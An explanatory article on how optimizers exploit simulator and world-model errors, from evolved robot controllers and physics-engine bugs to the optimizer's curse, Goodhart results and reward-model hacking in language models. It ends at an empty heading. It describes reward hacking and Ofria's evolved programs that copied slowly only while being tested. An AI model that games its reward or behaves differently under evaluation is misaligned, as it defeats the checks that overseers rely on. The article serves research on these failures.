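# Simulator exploitation in evolutionary robotics as a precedent for optimizing against imperfect world models

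## What does it mean to exploit a simulator or a world model?

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed a robot's control program instead of writing it. They start with a population of random programs, test each one, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat. The field took shape in the early 1990s, though Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to a suggestion Alan Turing made in the 1950s. Much of the breeding happens in a simulator, a program that people write from physics and measurements to compute what a robot would sense and how it would move. Researchers learned early on that a program can score well because of a mistake in the simulator and then fail on the robot.

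### How an evolutionary run works

One of the first complete runs used no simulator, so it shows the method plainly. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. The robot had to drive around a narrow looping corridor without hitting the walls. Its controller, which turned sensor readings into motor commands, was a very small neural network. The network had sixteen adjustable connections from sensors to motors, four among the two motor units, and a threshold for each motor, so a string of 22 numbers specified the whole controller.

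The run began with 80 such strings of small random numbers. A workstation loaded one string at a time, let the robot drive for about 24 seconds, and computed a score, which the field calls fitness:

Φ = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i)

Here V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the sensor closest to an obstacle, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second driving straight, and the third keeping away from walls. Because the factors multiply, a robot that spins on the spot at full speed scores zero.

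After all 80 strings had been tested, the computer drew parents for the next generation at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be drawn. It sometimes swapped segments between two parents, and it made small random changes to some of the numbers. The resulting 80 strings went through the same test, and this cycle continued for 100 generations. In the early generations, most controllers rotated in place, and the best ones moved forward at about 2 mm per second. By around the fiftieth generation, the best were driving smooth laps without touching a wall.

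The Khepera is round and its wheels turn equally well both ways, yet in every run the successful controllers drove with the six-sensor side in front, because those that went the other way tended to get stuck in corners. Their speed also peaked at 48 mm per second, although the motors allowed 80. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and a robot at full speed covers 24 mm in that time, which is too far in a corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. Floreano and Mondada had not asked for either behavior. Selection fitted the controllers to whatever affected the score, which here meant the properties of a real robot. In a simulator, selection fits controllers to the simulator's properties, whether or not those hold outside it.

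### Why researchers use simulators anyway

Testing 80 controllers in each of 100 generations took 8,000 trials. With five seconds of random driving between trials, each generation took about 39 minutes, so the run needed roughly 65 hours of robot time to produce one simple navigation behavior. The Khepera's designers had built it small and tough, so it ran for weeks despite crashing into things. Most robots of the period would have broken down. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Floreano and Mondada, 1998), a later review of the experiments, gives the battery life as 30 to 40 minutes, about one generation, which is one reason the robot drew its power through a cable.

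A simulator avoids most of these problems. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved obstacle avoidance for a simulated Khepera robot. A run of 1,000 evaluations, each made of two 20-second trials, took about 40 minutes on a workstation. The same trials on the physical robot would have taken about 11 hours. The advantage is much larger now that simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, as described in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025).

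In 1994, simulation did not clearly save time and effort. Floreano and Mondada pointed out that a good simulator could take specialist programmers months to build, and that a real camera delivered images faster than a computer could simulate them. Faster hardware has weakened that objection, but Aljalbout and colleagues still list realistic rendering and physical contact among the things simulators do badly.

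The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a sharper objection in 1992, as researchers were first proposing to evolve controllers in simulation. He considered it "a near certainty" that controllers developed successfully in simulation would not work at all on physical machines, because real sensors return fuzzy and sometimes wildly wrong readings, and the physics of a moving robot is hard to compute. "Near certainty" was too strong for simple robots in simple rooms. Jakobi and colleagues, who quote the warning, found that all the controllers they evolved in simulation behaved at least somewhat similarly on the real robot, a Khepera, and they suspected that Brooks had less tractable machines in mind. Floreano and Keller likewise report that the evolved controllers in the experiments they review behaved on real robots as they had in simulation.

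### Models, optimizers and the gap

The vocabulary of these experiments has since merged with that of machine learning. A *world model* is any model that predicts what follows from an action, such as a hand-built simulator, a set of equations, or a neural network trained on recordings. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the term a little more narrowly for robots, as a predictive model of how a system evolves under its own actions, and excludes programs that only generate plausible video. A *policy* is what roboticists call a controller. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for high-scoring policies or plans. Evolution is one, and so is a planner that tries a thousand action sequences in a model and keeps the best.

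Reinforcement learning is the most common optimizer in current work. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In the simplest version, all of its experience comes from the real environment, and gathering it can be slow, as it was with the Khepera. *Model-based reinforcement learning* reduces the need for real experience by using a model. The program gathers some real experience and fits a model that predicts the next situation, and often the reward, from the current situation and action. It then improves the policy, or plans, using *rollouts*, which are simulated runs inside that model. Many systems run the improved policy in the real environment to collect more data and repeat the cycle. As in evolution with a simulator, a search generates candidates and keeps those that score well in the model. One difference is that the model's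 rules are learned from data rather than written by a person, so nobody can find its mistakes by inspecting a line of code.

The *reality gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in the model and how it behaves in the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues instead use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the difference in a policy's score between them, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The distinction matters because no simulator is exact, but a policy still transfers well if the simulator is accurate about what the policy relies on.

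*Model exploitation* means scoring well by relying on the model's errors, so the score does not carry over to the real system. When the model is a simulator, this is usually called simulator exploitation. Random changes and a score are enough to produce it, without the cunning that the word "exploitation" suggests.

### Three ways to fail

People often use "exploiting the simulator" for failures that have different causes and need different repairs.

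A policy may fail just because the model was wrong. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021) describes groups of small robots that bunched up against the walls more in reality than in simulation. The likely cause was friction, since simulated robots slid along walls and past each other while real ones got stuck. An error like that would affect almost any controller that takes a robot near a wall, including one an engineer wrote without using the simulator.

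In model exploitation, a policy wins the search *because* the model is wrong. The clearest case comes from Karl Sims, who in the early 1990s evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes his attempt to evolve swimming. His simulator advanced time in small steps and assumed that motion stayed constant during each one. This is a fair approximation for ordinary movement, but when movement is very fast, the errors add up and the simulated body can gain energy from nowhere. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts used this energy to move quickly through the water. They outscored creatures that swam normally, and their descendants filled the population. In a milder case, Jakobi and colleagues saw a controller for the Khepera robot that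 circled its room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which only a noise-free simulated robot can keep doing.

The remaining failure can occur even when the model has no errors. When Sims tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to prolong the motion. The physics was sound, since a real tower also falls fast, but the score rewarded speed when Sims wanted locomotion. Machine-learning researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the reward is a poor stand-in for the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares it with model exploitation, where the predicted consequences are a poor stand-in for the true ones.

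The two problems therefore needed different fixes. The twitching swimmers required a change to the physics. Better physics would not have prevented the falling towers, and Sims instead changed the test to let each creature settle before the clock started.

A trial on the real system distinguishes a badly chosen goal from the other two failures. The tower would keep its high score in reality and still be useless, whereas a policy that depends on a modeling error would lose its score. The trial does not distinguish exploitation from plain model error, because in both cases the real score is lower than the simulated one. To separate them, researchers would need to know whether the policy would still have won the search if the error had been corrected beforehand, and they can rarely check this. The swarm study, for example, attributed the lower real scores to friction, but it also found that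 the few differences between search methods in simulation disappeared on the real robots. Some of the winning controllers may therefore have owed part of their simulated lead to details of the simulator.

A simulator's errors do damage when they change how controllers rank. Suppose two controllers would score 0.6 and 0.3 in reality. A simulator that scores every controller 0.2 too low gives them 0.4 and 0.1, so it still picks the better one. A second simulator scores the better controller correctly but gives the worse one 0.8. In a larger population where most controllers get their true scores, the second simulator's average error could be equal to the first's or even smaller, but it would still rank the worse controller above the better one. The formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is based on this kind of reversal.

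Engineers also classify these problems by where the mismatch occurs. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a dynamics gap (the simulated physics is inaccurate), a distribution gap (training did not cover the situations the robot meets) and an objective gap (simulated success is not real success, as when the simulator counts a part as correctly placed because it reaches the right depth, though it would not hold in a real fixture). This classification helps engineers choose a fix, but it doesn't show whether the search exploited the mismatch. A dynamics gap can produce a robot that is merely clumsy or a swimmer that twitches to take advantage of the faulty physics.

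### Training a policy and checking one

People use models to check existing policies as well as to produce new ones. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists both safety verification and policy optimization among the uses of a world model. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies the idea of the reality gap to simulation tests of driving systems. These tests can be partly real, as when a physical car drives among virtual traffic.

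*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team checked a learned model against real robots. The team adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show after a given series of movements. They ran eight versions of a policy through 80 combinations of scene and instruction in the generated video, had people judge each attempt, and compared the judgments with trials on real robots. The model ranked the policies in nearly the right order but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. This error is mostly harmless when comparing policies, because lowering every policy's score doesn't change their order. The team also used the model to look for unsafe behavior in scenes containing hazards, where a real trial could hurt someone.

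Nobody had trained those eight policies to do well in the video model, though, and it is unknown how much the good ranking depends on that. A long enough search against the same model might find policies that score much better in it than they would perform in reality. This is also a concern, though a weaker one, whenever developers revise a policy until it passes a simulated test, because repeated checking also selects for policies that score well in simulation.

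Model errors also do more harm when the model is used to test a policy than when it is used to train one. A later test on the real system can catch a bad policy that was trained in a flawed model, but if the flawed model is itself the test, the bad policy passes. Testing a policy in the same model it was trained in adds little protection against exploitation, because the same errors are present both times.

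The Khepera's controller consisted of 22 numbers, and its optimizer compared 80 candidates at a time. Today's policies are large neural networks, their world models may be video generators trained on footage from across the web, and the optimizers are far more powerful. A more powerful optimizer has more chances to find errors in the world model, while a richer model may contain fewer exploitable errors or more that go unnoticed. How far the results from small robots apply to these systems depends on which effect dominates, and on whether remedies that worked on a desktop robot still work when nobody can list what the model leaves out.

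## What did evolved robot controllers exploit?

Exploitation is easiest to see when researchers run the same search in several versions of one simulator and then test the winning controllers on a real robot. Jakobi and colleagues did this in 1995 with the Khepera robot. They evolved thirty controllers in simulators with different amounts of random noise and compared each controller's behavior in simulation and on the robot.

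### Thirty controllers and three levels of noise

Earlier simulators had given mixed results. One group's controllers for a crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the real one. Another group built a Khepera simulator from a table of recorded sensor readings, and its controllers worked on the robot only after a few more generations of evolution there. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that the table was too coarse. They instead wrote equations for the robot's sensors and wheels and fitted the constants to measurements. The infrared sensors, for example, shine light outward and register how much of it comes back. The simulator traced ten rays from each sensor and computed the reading as

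I = Σ cos βᵢ · (a/dᵢ² + b)

Here dᵢ is the distance along ray i to the nearest object, βᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, and the fitted constants a and b are 3515.0 and −91.4. The simulator updated ten times per simulated second. It left out features that seemed unimportant, such as the height of objects, and ignored differences between individual sensors.

A real Khepera's sensors and wheels also fluctuate at random. The team measured these fluctuations and built three simulators: one with no noise, one with noise of the measured size, and one with noise of twice the measured standard deviation. The third was relevant to a 1992 argument by Husbands and Harvey that a controller able to cope with more noise than the real robot produces might also cope with the simulator's other mistakes.

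In the first of two tasks, the robot had to cover ground in a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. Its score was V · (1 − √D), where V is the summed wheel speed and D measures how much more the robot turned one way than the other. Floreano and Mondada's similar formula also had a term for nearness to walls. Jakobi and colleagues dropped that term because a robot in such a cluttered arena has to avoid objects anyway to keep moving fast. In the second task, the robot started at one end of a larger arena, facing a random direction, and had to approach a desk lamp at the other end. It scored higher the closer it stayed to the lamp over the whole trial.

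For each task and noise level, the team ran evolution five times, with 1,000 evaluations per run. They then scored each resulting controller out of ten on the quality of its behavior in simulation and, separately, on how closely the real robot's behavior matched its simulated behavior.

| Task | Noise in simulator | Average quality | Average correspondence | Range of correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
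| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4–8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7–9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5–8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4–8 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6–10 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2–7 |

Realistic noise gave the best correspondence in both tasks, but the evidence is thin. The authors assigned the marks subjectively and said it was unclear what an objective measure would look like. Each average rests on five controllers, and the ranges overlap. One very bad controller also lowered the light-seeking average under double noise from about 6.3 to 5.4.

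The written comments beside the marks are more persuasive than the averages. Most controllers evolved without noise moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation. Of the ten evolved with double noise, nine moved more steadily or responded less on the real robot. The tenth, which scored 2, was "much noisier".

### Turning exactly ninety degrees

One of the obstacle avoiders evolved without noise circled its room in exact ninety-degree turns. It could repeat this lap indefinitely because, without noise, the same sensor readings always produced the same movement. The controller was blind on one side but still scored well, since the blindness mattered little when the lap never changed.

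The part of the strategy that depended on perfect repetition failed on the real Khepera. No two turns were alike, so the robot could not settle into a regular circuit and ended up hitting objects on its blind side. The judges gave it 5 for correspondence because the behavior was still recognizably the same.

Jakobi and colleagues found that noise-free simulation tended to produce brittle strategies, which did either extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. Each evaluation had only two trials, so a brittle controller with two lucky starts could outrank a sounder one. The ninety-degree turner got a quality mark of only 4 when tested repeatedly in simulation, so more simulated trials per evaluation might have caught some of its weakness. But they could not have shown that real turns vary, because turns in the noise-free simulation were perfectly repeatable.

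### Relying on too much noise

The controller that scored 2 was a good light seeker in the double-noise simulator, where its quality mark of 7 was the second highest in its group of five. But it was useless on the real robot, where it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

The controller used a light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. This is a standard way to steer toward a light, because the sensor that receives more light speeds up the far wheel and turns the robot. But when this robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit. The network sorted sensor readings into bands, and readings in the lowest band gave it no positive input. With little noise, the two readings never rose above that band together, so the robot twitched left and right without moving forward. With doubled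 noise, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings up at once, and the robot moved toward the lamp.

A made-up example shows why doubling the noise can matter so much. Suppose each reading falls short of the next band by twice the standard deviation of the real noise, and the noise in every reading is independent. Real noise then lifts a given sensor over the boundary about 2.3% of the time, and both sensors at once about 0.05% of the time. With doubled noise, the shortfall is only one standard deviation, so a given sensor crosses about 16% of the time and both cross at once about 2.5% of the time. At ten readings per second, the robot would get a push forward about every four seconds in the simulator but only about once every three minutes in reality, which is much longer than the twenty-second trials.

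Researchers add noise to stop controllers from depending on details the simulator gets wrong. But the choice of noise is also an assumption about the real robot, and if that assumption is wrong, a controller can depend on it too. Jakobi and colleagues called the support for the 1992 idea inconclusive, and averaged over both tasks, double noise gave hardly better correspondence between simulation and reality than no noise (6.1 against 5.9). Jakobi's later "minimal simulations" varied unreliable details from trial to trial, so controllers had no fixed setting to depend on.

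*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved e-puck robots, cites the 1995 result as evidence that careful validation and adequate treatment of noise reduce the reality gap. Jakobi and colleagues were more guarded. The Khepera is unusually easy to simulate, and they expected their approach to become impractical fairly quickly as the interaction between robot and surroundings grew more complex.

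### Errors in physics engines

Lehman and colleagues collected several cases in which evolution exploited a programming error in a physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact. Such errors are harder to allow for than sensor fluctuations, which researchers can measure, because nobody knows the errors are there.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. During the long steps, their bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision, and it then pushed them out with an upward force. That force added energy that had no physical source, and the robots used it to vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

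This exploit was visible on screen because a body with hardly any parts was gliding along by shaking. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, set a minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. Under the original calculation, the accuracy of the simulation depended on the robot's design, so selecting for speed also favored designs that were simulated inaccurately.

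Karl Sims's swimming creatures gained energy by twitching, and the creatures he evolved to jump exploited another error. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, a fault in the collision code threw it into the air. This raised its score, which depended on jumping. Again, the result looked wrong to anyone watching. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims directs visitors to a video of such outtakes.

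In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. A good program had to brake quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced programs with nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the computed force became too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to braking that would have been about the worst possible in reality.

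*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) reports eighty braking programs, each the best from a run of 200 generations with 1,000 programs per generation. The best of the eighty still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609. Feldt warned that the environment used to evaluate the programs had to be free of errors because it was "a single point of failure". An error in the evaluation affects which programs survive in every generation, not just one program and its descendants.

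Newer engines have had similar problems. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report that simulated robots commonly "explode", breaking apart at the joints because this throws the main body forward at high speed. They had reality gap problems with all three physics engines they tried. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train humanoid robots to copy movements from video, includes two penalties in its reward "to discourage exploiting simulator physics".

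A physics engine can also make errors that no policy benefits from. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined faulty contacts between objects in simulated tests of robot policies. In one comparison of eight models on seven tasks, these faults were rare in successful attempts and did not explain the gap between simulated and real results.

### How people found the exploits

None of these searches represented the simulator or its mistakes, and they could not distinguish a controller that could find a lamp from one that found it only with the help of excess noise.

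The same process can produce behavior that looks like deliberate deception. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on self-copying computer programs. He wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. Some programs now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, at random, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population. The programs were not aware of the test, but it selected for fast copiers that happened to copy slowly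 while being tested.

In the Khepera experiment, the researchers discovered the problem when they tested the real robot, then studied the network to find the cause. In the physics-engine cases, people noticed impossible movements or suspiciously high scores. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis note that exploding robots and unrealistic jumps are easy to dismiss. The noise-dependent light seeker was much harder to spot, because in simulation it looked like a slightly unsteady robot driving to a lamp.

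Published cases probably overrepresent conspicuous exploits. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that exploitation takes many forms, but not how often it happens. Jakobi and colleagues give a somewhat better idea of frequency because they report all thirty controllers. Most transferred reasonably well, and only one was close to a complete failure. But their robot was simple, and each search tried only about a thousand candidates.

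A test on real hardware can also miss some dependencies. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but Thompson then found that it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory.

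## Why does optimization find a model's errors?

Evolution, reinforcement learning and planning all rank candidates by their scores in a model. A candidate's score is S = V + E, where V is what the candidate would achieve in reality and E is the model's error about it. A candidate can rank first because V is high or because E is high, and a search that uses only S cannot distinguish the two. So even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the winner's error is usually positive.

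*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A firm that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to get less than it forecast, even if none of the estimates is biased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85.

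Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment slowly. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the firm picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported the average overestimate as 0.22. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to an error in their simulation model.

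### A longer search with ordinary errors

Suppose true values (V) and errors (E) are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is true value. For other variances, the share is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

On average, the best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 and has a true value of about 1.1. The best of 1,000, roughly the number of evaluations in one of the 1995 Khepera runs, scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3. Both the true value and the gap between it and the score have doubled. With a perfect model, the best of 1,000 would have a true value of 3.2. Errors as large as the real differences between candidates therefore reduce the gain by about 30%, and under these assumptions that percentage stays the same however long the search runs.

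Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it. In this example that means halving every score, which gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's value but doesn't change the winner, because the scores stay in the same order. The adjustment can change the winner only when some scores are less reliable than others, and it then requires knowing which ones.

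A firm can reduce the error in its estimate of a project by averaging several independent estimates, because their errors differ. Rerunning a controller in the same simulator averages out luck, such as a favorable starting position, but not an error in how the simulator models friction, which is the same in every run.

### When more search makes the result worse

The outcome changes if the errors are rare and large. Suppose a second model scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates exactly right, and a bug adds 10 points to the remaining one, whatever its true value. The table compares the average winner under the two models.

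| Candidates tried | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's score, rare bug | Winner's true value, rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

The buggy model is more accurate by the usual measure, with a root-mean-square error of 0.32 compared with 1 for the other model. It is also the better guide for a search of 100 candidates. But a search of 3,000 candidates finds about three that trigger the bug and effectively chooses among only those, so the score keeps rising while the real value falls.

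If this search continued, the real value would eventually recover, because all the candidates with the bug get the same 10 points and the search would start choosing the ones with the highest real value. With a *heavy-tailed* error, the real value may never recover, because the search can always find still larger errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A normally distributed error is light-tailed.

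*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for the case where value and error are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so in the limit the search does no better than a random pick. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

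Optimization selects for extreme scores, and when large errors are common enough, an extreme score is most likely to come from an error. A candidate's score is its true value plus the model's error. If both are standard normal, the most likely way to score 10 is a value of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly unusual numbers are much more likely than one extremely unusual number. If value stays normal but the error's probability density falls only as 1/x³, an error of 10 with a value of 0 is more than 30,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. An extreme score is then evidence of an extreme error and gives almost no information about the candidate's quality.

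*Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns language models, which developers often train to score highly on a *reward model*, a learned predictor of human approval. A reward model predicts a score, whereas a world model predicts consequences, but the argument applies to any score that is the sum of a value and an error. Developers usually also penalize the language model for departing from its starting behavior, as measured by KL divergence. Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. A policy that earns a reward of x in a fraction 1/x of its attempts gains about one point on average, and the KL divergence this requires shrinks toward zero as x grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that a stricter measure, Rényi divergence, does keep reward inflation finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

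Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied searches of limited length, in which a language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. They assumed that an answer's true quality has a maximum and is independent of the reward model's error. If the errors are normally distributed, raising N always improves the returned answer, and its true quality approaches the maximum. If the tail of the error distribution falls exponentially, quality levels off. If the tail is heavy, quality eventually returns to the average.

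The decline may appear only after a long search. In their simulations of up to 512 answers, real performance clearly declined at every level of accuracy they tried when the errors had the heaviest tails. With a milder heavy-tailed error, performance improved steadily up to 512, although in theory it must decline at some point. A developer who sees real performance rise throughout a search of 512 candidates therefore can't be sure it will keep rising in a search of 5,000.

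### Errors that favor bad candidates

These results assume that the error is unrelated to the true value, which is often false for simulators. In Robert Feldt's aircraft-brake simulator, for example, the overflow error raised the scores of some of the worst programs.

In that situation even normal errors can be harmful. Gui and colleagues proved that if bad candidates have the most variable scores, a long enough search ends below random choice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for where the trouble starts. Let correct answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, with correct answers scoring higher on average but wrong ones more spread out. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

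n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Suppose the model's scores for correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for wrong answers average 0. If the scores for wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates. If the standard deviation is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. This modest change in spread, which a test on typical wrong answers could easily miss, moves the crossover several hundredfold.

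When value and error are linked, a lighter-tailed error can be worse than a heavier-tailed one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. Selecting for a high score drove the true value to its minimum, and did so faster when the error's tail was lighter. They also found that if value and error are jointly normal and the value varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the true value even when the two are correlated.

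Measurements so far are fairly reassuring, but they cover only reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, including when they searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Gui and colleagues found few declines in real sets of answers, and all of those were in code generation. The known bugs in physics engines look more like the rare ten-point bonus, since a simulator can be accurate for nearly every ordinary movement and very wrong for an unusual one, although published bugs are also a selected sample.

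### Search moves to where the model has no data

So far each candidate's error has come from a fixed distribution, but a search over policies changes that distribution as well as selecting from it. A policy determines which states a robot gets into, so a new policy can lead to states that no earlier policy reached. A learned model has no data from those states, so its predictions there are guesses.

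Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast model-based reinforcement learning with the older engineering practice of system identification. In system identification, an engineer first runs a machine through its whole range of conditions, then derives an equation for it. Model-based reinforcement learning saves time by collecting data mostly along routes toward the goal, which leaves much of that range unexplored. In their tests on a simulated cart that balances a pole, a model trained only on such data predicted poorly elsewhere, even while its accuracy on familiar data was still improving.

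They also trained 1,000 models of the cart and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned when using it. The correlation was 0.59 when they measured accuracy on recordings of expert control. It was −0.06 when they measured accuracy on a grid covering all situations, so a model's average accuracy across the grid did not predict how much reward the planner would earn.

Even in the familiar region, two models can look equally accurate on held-out data and lead to very different behavior. Lambert and colleagues took a model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without reducing the model's measured accuracy. The reward dropped to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. They were attacking the model deliberately, so this was not an example of a planner exploiting an error.

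Suppose a model of a ten-by-ten maze has to predict the result of four possible moves in each cell, or 400 predictions in all. If it has missed one wall, it can still be more than 99% accurate. A robot moving at random would rarely run into that wall, but a planner looking for the shortest route will go through it whenever that saves steps. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) illustrate the problem with a three-step route to the goal that passes through a wall, where the legal route takes seven steps. They say that exploitation in practice is concentrated where data is thin and the model is uncertain. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) similarly calls false predictions in learned models "inherently a data coverage issue".

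A hand-written simulator has no training data, but its approximations still hold only under certain conditions. Selection for speed pushed Karl Sims's twitching swimmers outside those conditions.

Some systems collect new real data after each round of improvement, which helps correct errors that make a bad route look good. The policy tries the route and hits the wall, and the model is updated with the result. If the model instead wrongly predicts a wall across a good route, the error is harder to correct, because the policy avoids the route and never gathers the data that would reveal the mistake. A system that must learn from a fixed set of recordings corrects neither kind of error.

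### Almost every imperfect model can reverse a preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks which flawed models could mislead someone who uses them to compare policies, and proves that nearly all could. Its subject is a *transition model* T, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π if T were correct. A model T is exploitable with respect to the real dynamics T′ if there are two policies π and π′ such that

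J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The first policy does better than the second in the model but worse in reality. The reward function is the same in the model and in reality, so the disagreement can only come from the predicted consequences.

The main theorem is that such a pair exists unless the model and reality rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds whenever the set of available policies contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities.

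For any policy, the proof compares the direction of adjustment that raises its value fastest in the model with the one that raises it fastest in reality. Unless the two directions are exactly the same, some third direction raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The model's direction of steepest improvement is (1, 0) and reality's is (0.99, 0.14), only about eight degrees apart. A small step in the direction (0.1, −1) then improves the model score at a rate of 0.1 and worsens the real one at a rate of 0.041. The policies one small step forward and one small step back form the required pair. If the two directions of steepest improvement agree everywhere, a longer argument shows that the model and reality must rank all policies the same way.

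The reversals also occur among policies that someone might use, because the theorem holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that choose one action almost every time. It need not hold for a short list of finished policies, and the paper gives an example of three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition model. The paper found no simple general condition for when a finite list is safe from reversals.

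Reward hacking has the same structure, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that reward hacking is unavoidable on large policy sets. Their proof does not carry over directly, because changing the reward changes how much each visited state is worth, while changing the transition model changes which states a policy visits. The 2026 theorem covers both kinds of change and includes the 2022 result as a special case. The paper also proves that for any exploitable pair of transition models, one can construct a second reward function that produces the same reversal without changing the dynamics. The two failures are therefore mathematically close, even though they need different fixes.

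### How far ahead a model can be trusted

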